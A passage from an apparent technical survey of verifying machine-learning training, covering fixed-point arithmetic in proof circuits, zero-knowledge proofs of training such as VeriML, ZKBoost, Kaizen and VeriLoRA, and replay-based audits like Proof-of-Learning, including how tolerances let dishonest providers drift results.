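Additions and multiplications are enough for matrix products, but a training iteration also rounds and divides numbers, picks the larger of two, and applies functions such as the exponential. For each of these operations, VeriML either has the provider supply the answer and the circuit check it, or changes the training algorithm so that the operation is no longer needed.

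### Fixed-point numbers

VeriML turns decimals into whole numbers by multiplying every input by 2ˡ and truncating the result, where l is the number of binary places kept. With l = 8, the scale is 256, so 1.4 becomes 358.4, which truncates to 358. Negative numbers wrap around, so in a field with 23 elements, −5 is the same as 18, because 18 + 5 = 23, which counts as zero.

Multiplying two scaled numbers also multiplies their scales, so a product of two inputs has a scale of 2¹⁶. Numbers with different scales can't be added directly, so the circuit first multiplies the one with the smaller scale by a power of two. This adds little overhead because the factor is a constant.

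The second hand-worked iteration in the introduction raised the first weight from 1.4 to 1.43. Only one example, with input 1 and answer 2, affects this weight. The learning rate divided by the batch size is 0.05, which is 12.8 at this scale and rounds to 13.

| Step | Whole numbers | Scale | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 358 × 256 = 91,648 | 2¹⁶ | 1.398 |
| Error | 91,648 − 512 × 256 = −39,424 | 2¹⁶ | −0.602 |
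| Error × input | −39,424 × 256 = −10,092,544 | 2²⁴ | −0.602 |
| Shift | −10,092,544 × 13 = −131,203,072 | 2³² | −0.031 |
| New weight | 358 × 2²⁴ + 131,203,072 = 6,137,446,400 | 2³² | 1.429 |
| After truncation | 365 | 2⁸ | 1.426 |

The next iteration starts from 365. Small errors like this one matter less with more binary places. Zhao and colleagues trained a linear regression for 10,000 iterations with lengths between 4 and 48 bits. The model's average error fell quickly as the length grew, and at 32 bits they saw no obvious loss of accuracy. At a scale of 16, a learning rate of 0.05 becomes 0.8, and truncating that to zero would stop the model from learning.

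More places also fill VeriML's 254-bit field sooner. With l = 32, the first layer's products have a scale of 2⁶⁴. If the network then applies a cubic polynomial, as VeriML's does, the scale rises to 2²²⁴, and multiplying by the next layer's weights brings it to 2²⁵⁶. The results no longer fit in the field, so they wrap around, but every equation in the circuit still holds. A network with several layers therefore has to truncate during the iteration as well as at the end.

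### Checking an answer instead of computing it

Circuits have no division operation, but the provider can supply the result c of a/b, and the circuit can check that b × c = a. The circuit can check a square root the same way, by squaring the root the provider supplies. Zhao and colleagues use both for support vector machines, an older type of classifier.

A circuit can't safely check division just by testing whether the quotient times the divisor equals the dividend. Take 17/5 in the field with 23 elements. An honest provider truncates 3.4 to 3, but the check rejects this answer because 3 × 5 is 15. The false answer 8 passes, because 8 × 5 = 40 and 40 − 23 = 17.

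*ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) deals with this in a proof of training for XGBoost, a popular method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The provider also supplies the remainder, so the equation becomes 17 = 3 × 5 + 2, and the proof shows that the remainder lies between 0 and 4. A provider could still enter 8 with remainder 0, so the proof must also keep the quotient small enough that the product cannot wrap around. Both limits require comparisons, which take many more constraints than a multiplication. Zhao and colleagues describe only the multiplication.

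They apply the same principle to K-means, an algorithm that sorts data into k clusters. Each iteration assigns every example in the batch to the nearest cluster centre and then moves each centre to the average of its examples. For a batch of b examples, finding the nearest centres directly takes bk comparisons. Instead, the provider supplies the smallest distance for each example, and the circuit subtracts every distance from it. If the distances are 9, 4 and 16, the correct answer 4 gives −5, 0 and −12. A false answer of 9 gives 0, 5 and −7, and the positive number exposes it. The preprint's rule is that exactly one result must be zero and the rest negative. (An example equally close to two centres gives two zeros, so an honest provider would fail.)

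This probably doesn't avoid comparisons. In the small field, −5 is 18, and someone has to establish that 18 stands for a negative number. If the circuit reveals the differences, the client can read their signs, but it also learns something from each difference about the centres, which are the model it has not yet paid for. If the differences stay hidden, the proof needs a comparison for each one. The preprint doesn't specify whether the circuit reveals the differences.

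### Comparisons, ReLU and decision trees

To compare two numbers, the circuit has to split their difference into bits. If both numbers lie between 0 and 7, adding 8 keeps the result positive. Comparing 2 with 7 gives 2 − 7 + 8 = 3, or 0011 in binary, while comparing 7 with 2 gives 7 − 2 + 8 = 13, or 1101. The leading bit is 1 if the first number is at least as large as the second, and 0 otherwise. The provider supplies the bits, and each bit x needs a constraint x(x − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 satisfy. One more constraint ensures that the bits, weighted by powers of two, add up to the shifted difference. Comparing two 32-bit numbers takes 33 bits and therefore 34 constraints.

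The bits must not be able to represent numbers outside the field. In a field with 23 elements, a provider using five bits could write 3 as 26, or 11010 instead of 00011, which would flip the leading bit. Melissaris and colleagues point out that in XGBoost, a flipped comparison could let a provider pass off a tree that does not use the best splits. They choose a field whose size is a prime of the form 2ⁿ − 1, so that only zero can be written in two ways with n bits, and add a small check for that case.

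ReLU, a popular activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it needs a comparison for every value. For a batch of 128 images, the first two layers of the digit network need 32,768 comparisons, which take about 1.1 million constraints. Freivalds' check with a constant vector needs only 169,728 constraints for all eight matrix products. Zhao and colleagues suggest squaring each value instead of applying ReLU, which takes one constraint per value. They cite earlier work in which networks that square values reached 99 per cent accuracy.

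Decision trees consist almost entirely of comparisons. At each node, training involves finding the split that best separates the classes. With n examples and d features, a circuit that did this from the raw data would need nd inputs. VeriML uses binned counts instead, which reduces the number of inputs to kd, where k is the number of bins per feature. One of its test sets, on nursery-school admissions, has 12,960 examples with eight features, and VeriML reduces these 103,680 values to 27 bins.

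The proof described earlier shows that the counts in a node's branches add up to the node's own counts, but not that the provider divided the examples correctly. Suppose four applicants have two yes-or-no features. In one dataset the two features always agree, and in another they always differ, but both datasets have two yeses and two noes for each feature. If the provider splits on the first feature, the applicants in the "no" branch have two noes for the second feature when the features agree and two yeses when they differ. The counts add up in both cases, so a provider could report the wrong result for either dataset and base later splits on false counts. Melissaris and colleagues prevent this by proving that every histogram comes from the committed examples.

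### Replacing the sigmoid and softmax

VeriML's digit network and its logistic regression use the sigmoid function,

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Zhao and colleagues replace it with a cubic polynomial, which takes two constraints, one for x² and one for x³. The Taylor cubic, −x³/48 + 0.25x + 0.5, follows the curve closely near zero. The Remez algorithm instead looks for the polynomial with the smallest maximum error over a chosen range. For inputs from −5 to 5, they obtain −0.004x³ + 0.197x + 0.5.

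At x = 5 the Remez polynomial gives −0.5 + 0.985 + 0.5 = 0.985, close to the sigmoid's true value of 0.993. The Taylor cubic gives −2.604 + 1.25 + 0.5 = −0.854, although a sigmoid is never negative.

| Input | Sigmoid | Remez | Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.693 | 0.729 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.985 | −0.854 |
| 7 | 0.999 | 0.507 | −4.896 |
| 10 | 1.000 | −1.530 | −17.833 |

The Remez polynomial is less accurate near zero and fails outside its input range. It peaks at an input just above 4 and then falls, so an input of 7 gives about one half when it should give almost 1. Zhao and colleagues warn that the range has to suit the inputs, but no constraint in the circuit rejects an input outside it.

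They also tested a piecewise version of the sigmoid, which needs a comparison at each boundary between pieces. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Sigmoid | Remez | Taylor | Piecewise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.49 | 95.58 | 87.82 | 96.15 |
| US census | 87.81 | 86.17 | 85.11 | 85.84 |
| Banknotes | 73.41 | 73.24 | 72.60 | 73.29 |

On the digits, the Remez polynomial does as well as the sigmoid, while the Taylor cubic loses almost eight percentage points. The piecewise version is more accurate than Remez on two of the three datasets, although Zhao and colleagues conclude that Remez performs better than the other two approximations. The piecewise version's disadvantage is the number of constraints it needs. Zhao and colleagues also describe VeriML's accuracy loss as negligible, which fits the digits and the banknotes better than the census data,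 where Remez loses 1.6 points. The preprint doesn't report how much the results vary across repeated runs, so the smallest differences may be chance.

Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, whereas VeriML squares each score before dividing. For scores of 3, 1 and −3, the exponentials give proportions of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002. The squares are 9, 1 and 9, so the proportions become 0.47, 0.05 and 0.47. A strongly negative score, which gives a class a proportion near zero under softmax, gives it the same proportion as a positive score of equal size under VeriML.

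Training with this substitute failed at a fixed learning rate, possibly because the gradient now includes a division by the correct class's score and so becomes very large when that score is near zero. The network reached 93.09 per cent with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step for each weight. But Adam needs a square root and a division for each of the network's roughly 118,000 weights, and VeriML's fingerprints and checkpoints don't cover Adam's running averages.

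### The client gets a different algorithm

Because of these substitutions, the proof covers a modified training algorithm. A client who wanted an ordinary sigmoid network learns only that the provider correctly trained a fixed-point network with cubic activations.

The provider must use the circuit's fixed-point arithmetic in every iteration, even if the client checks only ten, because each fingerprint has to match exactly. Zhao and colleagues did not compare VeriML's speed with that of standard machine-learning packages, because those packages don't calculate in fixed point. A provider would have to give up the packages' heavily optimized code, and a comparison between proving an iteration and running the same circuit without a proof does not include that loss.

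If the client only wants an accurate model, a good substitute for the original algorithm may be enough. Melissaris and colleagues trained XGBoost with fixed-point numbers and a piecewise sigmoid, and its accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the standard version's in every setting they tried. A client who wants to reproduce a published result, or has promised a regulator a particular procedure, needs the original algorithm. Hyperparameters chosen for the original may not work with the substitute, as the failure with a fixed learning rate shows.

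### Lookup tables

Newer proof systems use tables to bring the circuit much closer to the original functions. The provider and client agree on a public table of inputs and outputs, which for ReLU might contain (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The provider then proves that every pair it used is in the table, without revealing which ones it used. Cryptographers call this proof a lookup argument. It can also replace splitting numbers into bits, because a table of all the numbers in an interval can be used to prove that a hidden number lies in that interval, as *Certified but Private* explains.

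Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, use lookups to prove the fine-tuning of language models. Suppose the table holds the numbers 1 to 5 and the provider looked up 3, 5 and 3. The provider commits to these values and to the number of times it used each table entry. The client then draws a random number β, and the proof shows that

1/(β+3) + 1/(β+5) + 1/(β+3) = 2/(β+3) + 1/(β+5)

If one of the values had been 7, the left side would contain 1/(β+7), which has no matching term on the right, so the two sides would agree for only a few values of β. To check input-output pairs, the provider first combines each pair into one number using another random factor. As with Freivalds' check, the random numbers must come after the commitment.

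Melissaris and colleagues use a similar equation for histograms. If example j falls into bin aⱼ and adds vⱼ to it, and Tᵢ is the total in bin i, then

Σ vⱼ/(X + aⱼ) = Σ Tᵢ/(X + i)

has to hold for a random X. This ties the totals to the individual examples, which adding up the branches in VeriML does not.

Tables have a limited size. *NanoZK* (2026) describes tables with 65,536 entries for running language models, which puts the inputs 1/4,096 apart over a range from −8 to 8. The tables changed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by less than 0.0001. For wider ranges, Liao and colleagues split the exponent into digits. For example, e⁻¹²³ equals e⁻¹⁰⁰ × e⁻²⁰ × e⁻³, so three tables with ten entries each can replace one with a thousand. Their system uses five tables of 65,536 entries.

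Lookups already work for training. Liao and colleagues use them in the forward and backward passes, including for the derivative of the activation function. They have run their system on models with up to 13 billion parameters, with one example per batch. Melissaris and colleagues have proved the training of 100 trees on real datasets. Both systems still use fixed-point numbers.

Liao and colleagues also leave out the divisions and square roots of AdamW, because they prove the weight update with matrix operations alone. Their softmax avoids division by having the provider supply the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated scores and subtract it from each score. The three checks they list for softmax do not test whether the resulting attention weights in each row add up to one. Without such a test, a provider could supply a different logarithm and scale a whole row up or down.

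A missing range check is easy to overlook, so proof software tends to add too many. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined the circuits that two widely used frameworks produce for running models. Each operation has its own range checks, even where a neighbouring operation already guarantees the range. The researchers' tool removed 25.5 per cent of the constraints on average, and 48.7 per cent in the best case, without letting any false result pass.

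### Proofs that allow for rounding

Even with perfect tables, the provider proves that it "exactly executed a computation that only approximates the desired function" (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025, *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*). That paper removes the finite field and runs the sum-check protocol on real or complex numbers with rounding. In the earlier example, the verifier would now accept any value of g(0) + g(1) within a tolerance δ of 19, instead of requiring exactly 19.

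This lets a dishonest provider shrink its error a little in each round until the error falls below δ, whereas in the exact protocol it must hope for one lucky random number. Bitan and colleagues prove that the verifier will probably still reject the claim if its original error exceeds a second, much larger bound Δ.

The gap between the two bounds is wide. For the sum of products of two lists of about a billion numbers each, Δ must be 2¹¹¹ times δ for the protocol to catch a false claim half the time. To miss fewer than one false claim in a billion, it must be about 2²²⁷ times δ. An ordinary 64-bit floating-point number has 53 bits of precision, so an honest provider would need several machine words for each number in the proof. Bitan and colleagues expect this to still be faster than finite-field arithmetic but have not measured it.

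Their protocol covers a single long sum. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) later extended it to whole circuits of additions and multiplications. The client chooses an error tolerance Δ, and the protocol sets a smaller bound Δ₀. A provider always passes if its output is within Δ₀ of the exact real-number result, and fails with high probability if its output is off by more than Δ. The number of extra bits that guarantees this grows roughly in proportion to the circuit's depth.

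The exact result is a more natural target than a fixed-point copy, but a GPU working in 16-bit precision does not compute it. Either the provider must calculate more precisely, or the client must make both bounds large enough to allow for ordinary rounding, which also lets a dishonest provider introduce errors of the same size. The circuits also contain no division, exponentials or ReLU, so a training iteration would still need polynomial substitutes. Das and colleagues have a zero-knowledge version, but the amount of data the parties exchange grows almost in proportion to the secret input. For a training iteration, that input includes the weights, so the proof would not be short.

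Both papers prove theorems, and neither reports an implementation for training. Short proofs built on this basis would also need a commitment scheme that stays secure when the committed values are only approximate, which Bitan and colleagues list as an open problem.

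## Proving every iteration instead of a sample

A provider that can put one training iteration into a circuit can in principle prove all of them. A zero-knowledge proof of training shows that a hidden model is the result of running an agreed procedure on a committed dataset. Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, gave the idea its formal definition. Melissaris and colleagues write the proved relation as three equations:

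C_M = Com(M; r),  C_D = Com(D; ρ),  M = Train(D)

The client knows the procedure Train and the two commitments, C_M and C_D. The provider does not have to reveal the model M, the dataset D or the commitments' random values r and ρ.

An audit that checks 13 of 10,000 iterations at random has a 0.13 per cent chance of finding a single altered one. A full proof fails verification if even one iteration is wrong, except with negligible probability. In the system of Liao and colleagues, the chance that a false value passes a lookup is at most the number of values checked divided by the size of the field, which is about 2²⁵⁴. With a trillion values per iteration and 10,000 iterations, that chance is at most about 1 in 2²⁰⁰. A greater risk is that someone breaks the commitment scheme, which the system assumes nobody can do.

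If every iteration is proved, the parties also don't have to agree on a source of randomness for choosing iterations or worry about when the provider learns which ones were chosen.

VeriML already hides the weights, but its client supplies the data. A proof of training can also hide the data, which suits a company that trains on its own records and wants to prove its training to outsiders. The proof does not hide the training procedure, which may be a trade secret, because the procedure is built into the public checking algorithm, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out. When the data is hidden, a provider who chooses the dataset can also add poisoned examples before committing to it. Melissaris and colleagues suggest also proving properties of the dataset, such as that it excludes certain copyrighted material.

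### Merging thousands of proofs into one

Liao and colleagues' system, later renamed VeriLoRA, produces a separate set of proofs for every iteration. For a model with 7 billion parameters, each iteration comes with 183 megabytes of commitments and takes the client 2.2 seconds to check. Over 10,000 iterations, this adds up to as much as 1.8 terabytes of commitments and about six hours of checking, compared with 2.4 gigabytes and half a minute for 13 sampled iterations.

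Recursive composition keeps the final proof short. Checking a proof is a computation, so the provider can put the check into a circuit too. The proof for iteration 2 then shows that iteration 2 correctly leads from state 1 to state 2 and that a valid proof exists for state 1. The proof for iteration 3 contains a check of the proof for iteration 2, and so on. After 10,000 iterations, the client checks only the last proof and confirms that the chain began at the agreed initial state.

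This adds a proof checker to the circuit for every iteration. Kaizen, the system that Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) present in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, reduces that extra work by combining the openings of many commitments, so that the circuit doesn't have to check each one separately. They report that proving is 43 times as fast as with general-purpose recursive proofs. The final proof is 1.36 megabytes and takes the client about a tenth of a second to check, however long the run was. Since the provider has a complete proof after every iteration, nobody has to fix the number of iterations in advance.

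The provider can also merge proofs in pairs, much like the hashes in a Merkle tree. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach. Each merge checks that the first proof ends at the state where the second begins, and 14 rounds reduce 10,000 proofs to one. Once training is over, different machines can prove different iterations at the same time, which shortens the wait without reducing the total computation.

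### From logistic regression to neural networks

Garg and colleagues built their proof for logistic regression, a model with a single layer of weights. They combined SNARKs with MPC-in-the-head, in which the prover simulates several parties computing on shares of the secret data and then reveals some of the parties' records. For models this simple, a provider may not need to prove the iterations at all. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) instead bases the proof on how close the final weights are to the best possible ones.

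Proofs of training for deep networks soon followed. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) combined proofs across layers and training steps without having to follow the order in which the provider computed those layers and steps. According to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025), the system could prove the forward and backward passes of a network with 10 million parameters in tens of seconds.

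Kaizen added the recursion. Abbaszadeh and colleagues tested it on VGG-11, an image classifier that also has 10 million parameters, using batches of 16 images. Liang and colleagues report that proving takes about 15 minutes per iteration, while an early version of the Kaizen paper gave 22. At 15 minutes each, proving 10,000 iterations would take about 104 days. Proving 13 would take 3 hours and 15 minutes, or slightly less because a client can check 13 proofs without merging them. Those 13 checks have a 99 per cent chance of catching a provider who skipped 30 per cent of the work.

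Newer systems are faster. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) proves the training of a recurrent network, which processes text in sequence and reuses the same weights at each position. Proving one iteration takes 70 seconds for a network with 12 million parameters. The final proof is 165 kilobytes and takes 20 milliseconds to check. This network differs too much from VGG-11 for us to attribute the whole improvement to the proof system.

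### Boosted trees

Each XGBoost iteration adds one decision tree. Repeating the training inside a circuit would require sorting examples into branches without revealing where they go, and building each tree only after the previous one was complete. ZKBoost (Melissaris et al., February 2026) instead works backwards from the finished model.

The provider runs every example through all the trees and records which leaf it reaches in each tree and how the prediction changes after each one. The trees depend on one another only through these recorded predictions, so the provider can prove them separately and in parallel. The proof for each tree rebuilds the gradient totals from the leaves up to the root, then checks that every split was the best one available and that every leaf has the right weight.

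The proof covers the complete training run, from grouping feature values into bins to pruning branches that don't help. Melissaris and colleagues tested ZKBoost on data about breast cancer, credit defaults and forest cover. They found that a version adapted to random forests, a simpler kind of tree model, was three to six times as fast as Sparrow, an earlier system. But ZKBoost requires the provider and client to run the protocol together, so unlike Kaizen, it doesn't give the client a short proof that others can check later.

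### Fine-tuning language models

Low-rank fine-tuning suits proofs because most of the model never changes. VeriLoRA proves the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The trainable matrices modify only one of the weight matrices in each attention layer. The protocol doesn't prove how the provider chose the text for each iteration, so a client would need to check separately that the text came from the agreed dataset.

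The two to four minutes of proving per iteration cited in the introduction don't include the commitments, which took another 156 to 554 seconds in Liao and colleagues' tests. Xia and colleagues ran the same code and timed proving and commitments together, leaving out one-off work such as committing to the frozen weights. With 7 billion parameters, an iteration took 38 seconds for a text of 64 tokens and 253 seconds for 2,048 tokens. With 13 billion parameters, it took 45 to 327 seconds. Checking took 12 to 47 seconds per iteration in Xia and colleagues' tests, longer than Liao and colleagues had reported.

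Xia and colleagues say the longest proof for a 7-billion-parameter model takes 11,100 times as long as an ordinary training step. That implies an ordinary step takes 0.023 seconds, but the forward pass alone should take about 0.09 seconds at the GPU's peak speed. The ratio is therefore probably too high, and the published estimate of about 1,000 is more plausible.

Akgül and colleagues' system, Verifiable Fine-Tuning, proves more of the procedure. Its proofs cover the committed dataset, the choice of each batch, the forward and backward passes, and the AdamW update with its running averages. The provider can also prove that it kept to quotas, such as a maximum number of medical texts per pass over the data, without revealing which texts it used. Akgül and colleagues report 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per iteration with texts of 2,048 tokens, and a merged proof of 4 to 6 megabytes that takes less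 than 200 milliseconds to check.

These times are hard to interpret because, as Xia and colleagues note, the paper doesn't report the size of the base model. Akgül and colleagues estimate that the circuit grows with the number of trainable weights and the length of the text. Their estimate leaves out the frozen weights, although every text has to pass through them. In VeriLoRA, just opening the commitments to the frozen weights takes about 11.5 seconds per iteration for a 7-billion-parameter model.

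Verifiable Fine-Tuning also weakens the guarantee that a single bad iteration will be caught. Its circuit accepts an updated weight that is within a tolerance of the exact result, to allow for rounding and approximated functions. With the system's default of 14 binary places, the smallest step is 1/16,384. If the tolerance were one such step, a provider who used all of it in the same direction every time could shift a weight by up to 0.61 over 10,000 iterations, and every proof would still be valid. Akgül and colleagues consider attacks that exceed the tolerance, but not ones that accumulate permitted errors.

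The table multiplies out the reported times, ignoring any savings from parallel machines.

| System | Model | One iteration | 13 iterations | 10,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Image classifier, 10 million parameters | 15 min | 3 h 15 min | 104 days |
| SUMMER | Recurrent network, 12 million | 70 s | 15 min | 8 days |
| VeriLoRA | Language model, 7 billion, 2,048 tokens | 253 s | 55 min | 29 days |
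| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Language model, size not reported | 17–31 s | 4–7 min | 2–4 days |

### Whether cheaper proofs make sampling unnecessary

If proving an iteration becomes ten times as fast, a full proof and a sampled one both take a tenth of the time. The ratio between them stays the same, but a client can have more iterations proved in the same time. The next table gives the time spent on proofs as a multiple of the training time for a run of 10,000 iterations.

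| Proving one iteration, compared with running it | All 10,000 | 300 sampled | 13 sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times as long | 1,000 | 30 | 1.3 |
| 100 times as long | 100 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 10 times as long | 10 | 0.3 | 0.013 |

Proving an iteration now takes about a thousand times as long as running it, so even 13 proofs take longer than the whole training run. If proving became ten times faster, those 13 proofs would add only modestly to the training time, but proving every iteration would still take a hundred times as long as training. Proving every iteration will add little time only if a proof takes a fraction of the time of the iteration itself, and current systems are far from that. In VeriLoRA, the provider has to recompute all the intermediate values in the finite field before starting the cryptography. Xia and colleagues found that this step took about 40 seconds, or 16 per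 cent of the proving time, for the 7-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens. They suggest training in number formats that a proof system can use directly, which would remove most of this step, but it is not yet known whether training would stay accurate in such formats.

Some improvements in proving do little for a sampled audit. Better ways of merging proofs hardly matter to a client who receives only 13 of them. One-off work, such as committing to the frozen weights, is spread over 13 proofs instead of 10,000. A sampled audit also requires the provider to record a commitment in every iteration, and faster proofs don't reduce that work. If recording adds 5 per cent to the training time, it adds more than the 13 proofs do in the last row of the table.

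The client can also use the time saved to run more checks. If proofs become ten times as fast, 130 checks take as long as 13 do now. The audit then has a 95 per cent chance of detecting tampering when 2.3 per cent of iterations are corrupted, down from about 21 per cent. But its chance of finding a single altered iteration rises only from 0.13 to 1.3 per cent. A client worried about targeted tampering therefore needs a full proof, or a sample covering nearly the whole run, to be confident of catching it.

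Proving every iteration may also be worth the extra work when the run is short. A model with 100 boosted trees takes only 100 iterations to train, so an audit that proves 29 of them avoids at most 71 per cent of the work. In a run of a million iterations, 29 checks are a negligible share of the total and are about as likely to expose widespread cheating as they are in the shorter run.

For the largest models, researchers still plan to sample iterations. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a design for verifying the training of language models from scratch with hundreds of billions of parameters. The trainer commits to intermediate results in every iteration, and an auditor picks which iterations the trainer must prove. Within a chosen iteration, the proof checks only a random selection of the calculations.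 The proof would reproduce the GPU's 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, so the trainer wouldn't have to switch to fixed-point numbers.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training. Most of the increase comes from making GPU calculations repeat exactly, and the estimate excludes the work of producing the proofs. Nobody has built the system yet, and the researchers expect a proof of concept to take about three years.

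Akgül and colleagues also return to sampling when many parties train a model together. Each participant proves only some of its iterations, and the coordinator checks a random subset of those proofs. The planned audits cover 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the iterations in each round. A participant who alters a single iteration would go undetected at least 80 per cent of the time, even though each checked proof is as strong as in a full proof of training.

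## Recomputing sampled iterations on different hardware

Replaying an iteration on similar hardware takes about as long as running it the first time, while proving it takes about a thousand times as long. For a run of 10,000 iterations, thirteen replays would add 0.13 per cent to the computation. This would rise to about 3 per cent if the provider saves a checkpoint only every 50 iterations and the auditor has to run forward from the nearest earlier one. But the auditor needs suitable hardware and access to the weights and batches.

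The auditor must also decide whether the replayed result matches the recorded one, even though honest machines can differ in the last digits.

### Proof-of-Learning

Proof-of-Learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, compares the results within a tolerance. The trainer saves the weights every k iterations. For every iteration, it also records which examples were in the batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. It encrypts this record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it with a timestamp. This prevents anyone else from copying the record and claiming to have trained the model first.

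The verifier first checks the initial weights. If the trainer claims to have drawn them at random, the verifier uses a statistical test to compare each layer with the distribution it should have come from. Weights fail this test after seven training iterations on average for a small image classifier and after one for a larger one. A trainer who started from an existing model must also supply a valid record for that model.

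The verifier then replays the intervals with the largest weight changes. For each one, it loads the saved weights, runs k iterations on the recorded batches and measures how far the result is from the next saved weights. A common measure is the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. In the hand-worked iteration from the introduction, the honest weights were (1.4, 0.3) and the shortened computation gave (1.2, 0.4), so the distance is √(0.2² + 0.1²), or about 0.22. The interval passes if the distance is within an agreed tolerance.

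The tolerance must be larger than any distance that honest replays produce. It must also be smaller than the distance between two models trained independently from different starting weights, or the record of one model could pass for the other's. Jia and colleagues compared these distances for a small image classifier trained for 78,000 iterations. When they replayed one iteration at a time, the largest error was 0.1 per cent of the distance between two unrelated models. When they repeated the whole run from the same initial weights with the same batches, the error was 95.5 per cent of that distance.

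The software's deterministic mode reduced that error to 57 per cent, but it slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. On a larger network it didn't reduce the error at all. Replays therefore have to be short, and each must restart from a state the trainer recorded.

Jia and colleagues suggest setting the tolerance to the average size of a few training updates. This is loose when each interval is a single iteration, because a provider who skips an average-sized update ends up only about one update away from the correct result. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) cites later work showing that a record could pass Proof-of-Learning's test without honest training.

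### Why honest machines disagree

In the earlier example of 100 + 0.4 + 0.4, rounding made the sum depend on the order of the additions. The difference between two orders can be as large as the correct answer. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that adds 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in a 16-bit format. If the machine adds from left to right, the first two numbers cancel and the result is 1. If it adds the last two first, their exact sum is −65,503. The machine rounds this to −65,504, because the numbers the format can store at this size are 32 apart. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

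Programmers do not usually choose the order of additions. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads and combines their partial results, and GPUs with different numbers of cores split it differently. Badash and colleagues multiplied two short vectors whose exact product is 0.002 and got 0 on an NVIDIA L40S and 0.0020 on an NVIDIA A100.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox et al., 2026) lists other causes. Some processors compute a × b + c in one step and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51 gives 0.0029 with one rounding and 0 with two. Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, whereas NVIDIA's keep them by default. Random number generators also differ between platforms, so the same seed produces different numbers.

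The deterministic mode in most machine-learning software makes a run repeatable on the same machine, but not on a different type of machine. Srivastava and colleagues got identical results each time they repeated a run on the same type of GPU. When they used three different types of GPU, the same software, seed and deterministic settings produced three different models.

### What a tolerance gives away

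Suppose honest replays of an interval differ by up to 0.01. With a tolerance of 0.005, the auditor would reject some honest providers. With a tolerance of 0.01, a dishonest provider can shift the result by almost 0.01 in every interval. These shifts add up because each replay starts from the provider's recorded state, which already includes the earlier shifts. Starting from the recorded state also keeps honest rounding differences from adding up in the audit. Xia and colleagues reject all tolerances because of this gradual drift.

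Longer intervals make the problem worse. The provider stores fewer states, but honest replays have more time to diverge and so need a wider tolerance. A wide tolerance let an unfinished segment pass in SciCheck.

Su and colleagues measured how much a dishonest provider could change a model's answers while staying within a tolerance on weight distance. They used the attack described earlier, in which the provider adds a multiple of a second gradient that pushes the model towards a wrong answer on a chosen sample. From 10,000 test samples, they picked the 100 that the model got right by the narrowest margin, and tried to switch each answer to the model's second choice. For 100 iterations, the provider added as much of the second gradient as the check would allow. With no check, the attack changed 86 per cent of the answers in the language model Qwen3-4B and all of them in the other two models.

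The table shows the percentage of targets that the provider changed while still passing the check. OVIG is Su and colleagues' own method.

| Model and check | 1 iteration per replay | 10 | 100 | 400 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (news topics), weight distance | 2 | 4 | 5 | 11 | 11 |
| Qwen3-4B, weight distance | 0 | 5 | 13 | 31 | 100 |
| ResNet-152 (images), weight distance | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
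| All three models, OVIG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For weight distance, the tolerance was the largest difference between honest runs in the calibration. The experiment tests only Proof-of-Learning's distance measure, not its method of choosing intervals. For ResNet-152, though, choosing different intervals would not have helped much, since most attacks passed even when the auditor replayed every iteration separately.

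### Comparing gradients instead of weights

OVIG also replays an interval from a committed state, but it compares gradients rather than the final weights themselves. The auditor computes the gradient at the weights it obtained and at the weights the provider recorded, using the same batch, then compares the two gradients one weight at a time.

Gradients show some differences more clearly than weights do because they depend on how strongly each weight affects the loss. Suppose a change of 0.01 in one weight shifts the gradient by 1, and the same change in another weight shifts it by only 0.01. The weight distance is the same in both cases, but the gradient difference is a hundred times larger in the first. Su and colleagues add that clipping and scaling can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights.

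OVIG sorts the differences between gradient values and records them at 23 percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th. It does this for both absolute and relative differences, and every percentile value must stay within a boundary set in advance. A single L2 distance can't show how the error is spread. It is 1 if 10,000 gradient values are each off by 0.01, and also 1 if one value is off by 1 and the rest are exact. The percentiles distinguish these cases because the single large error would stand out at the 100th.

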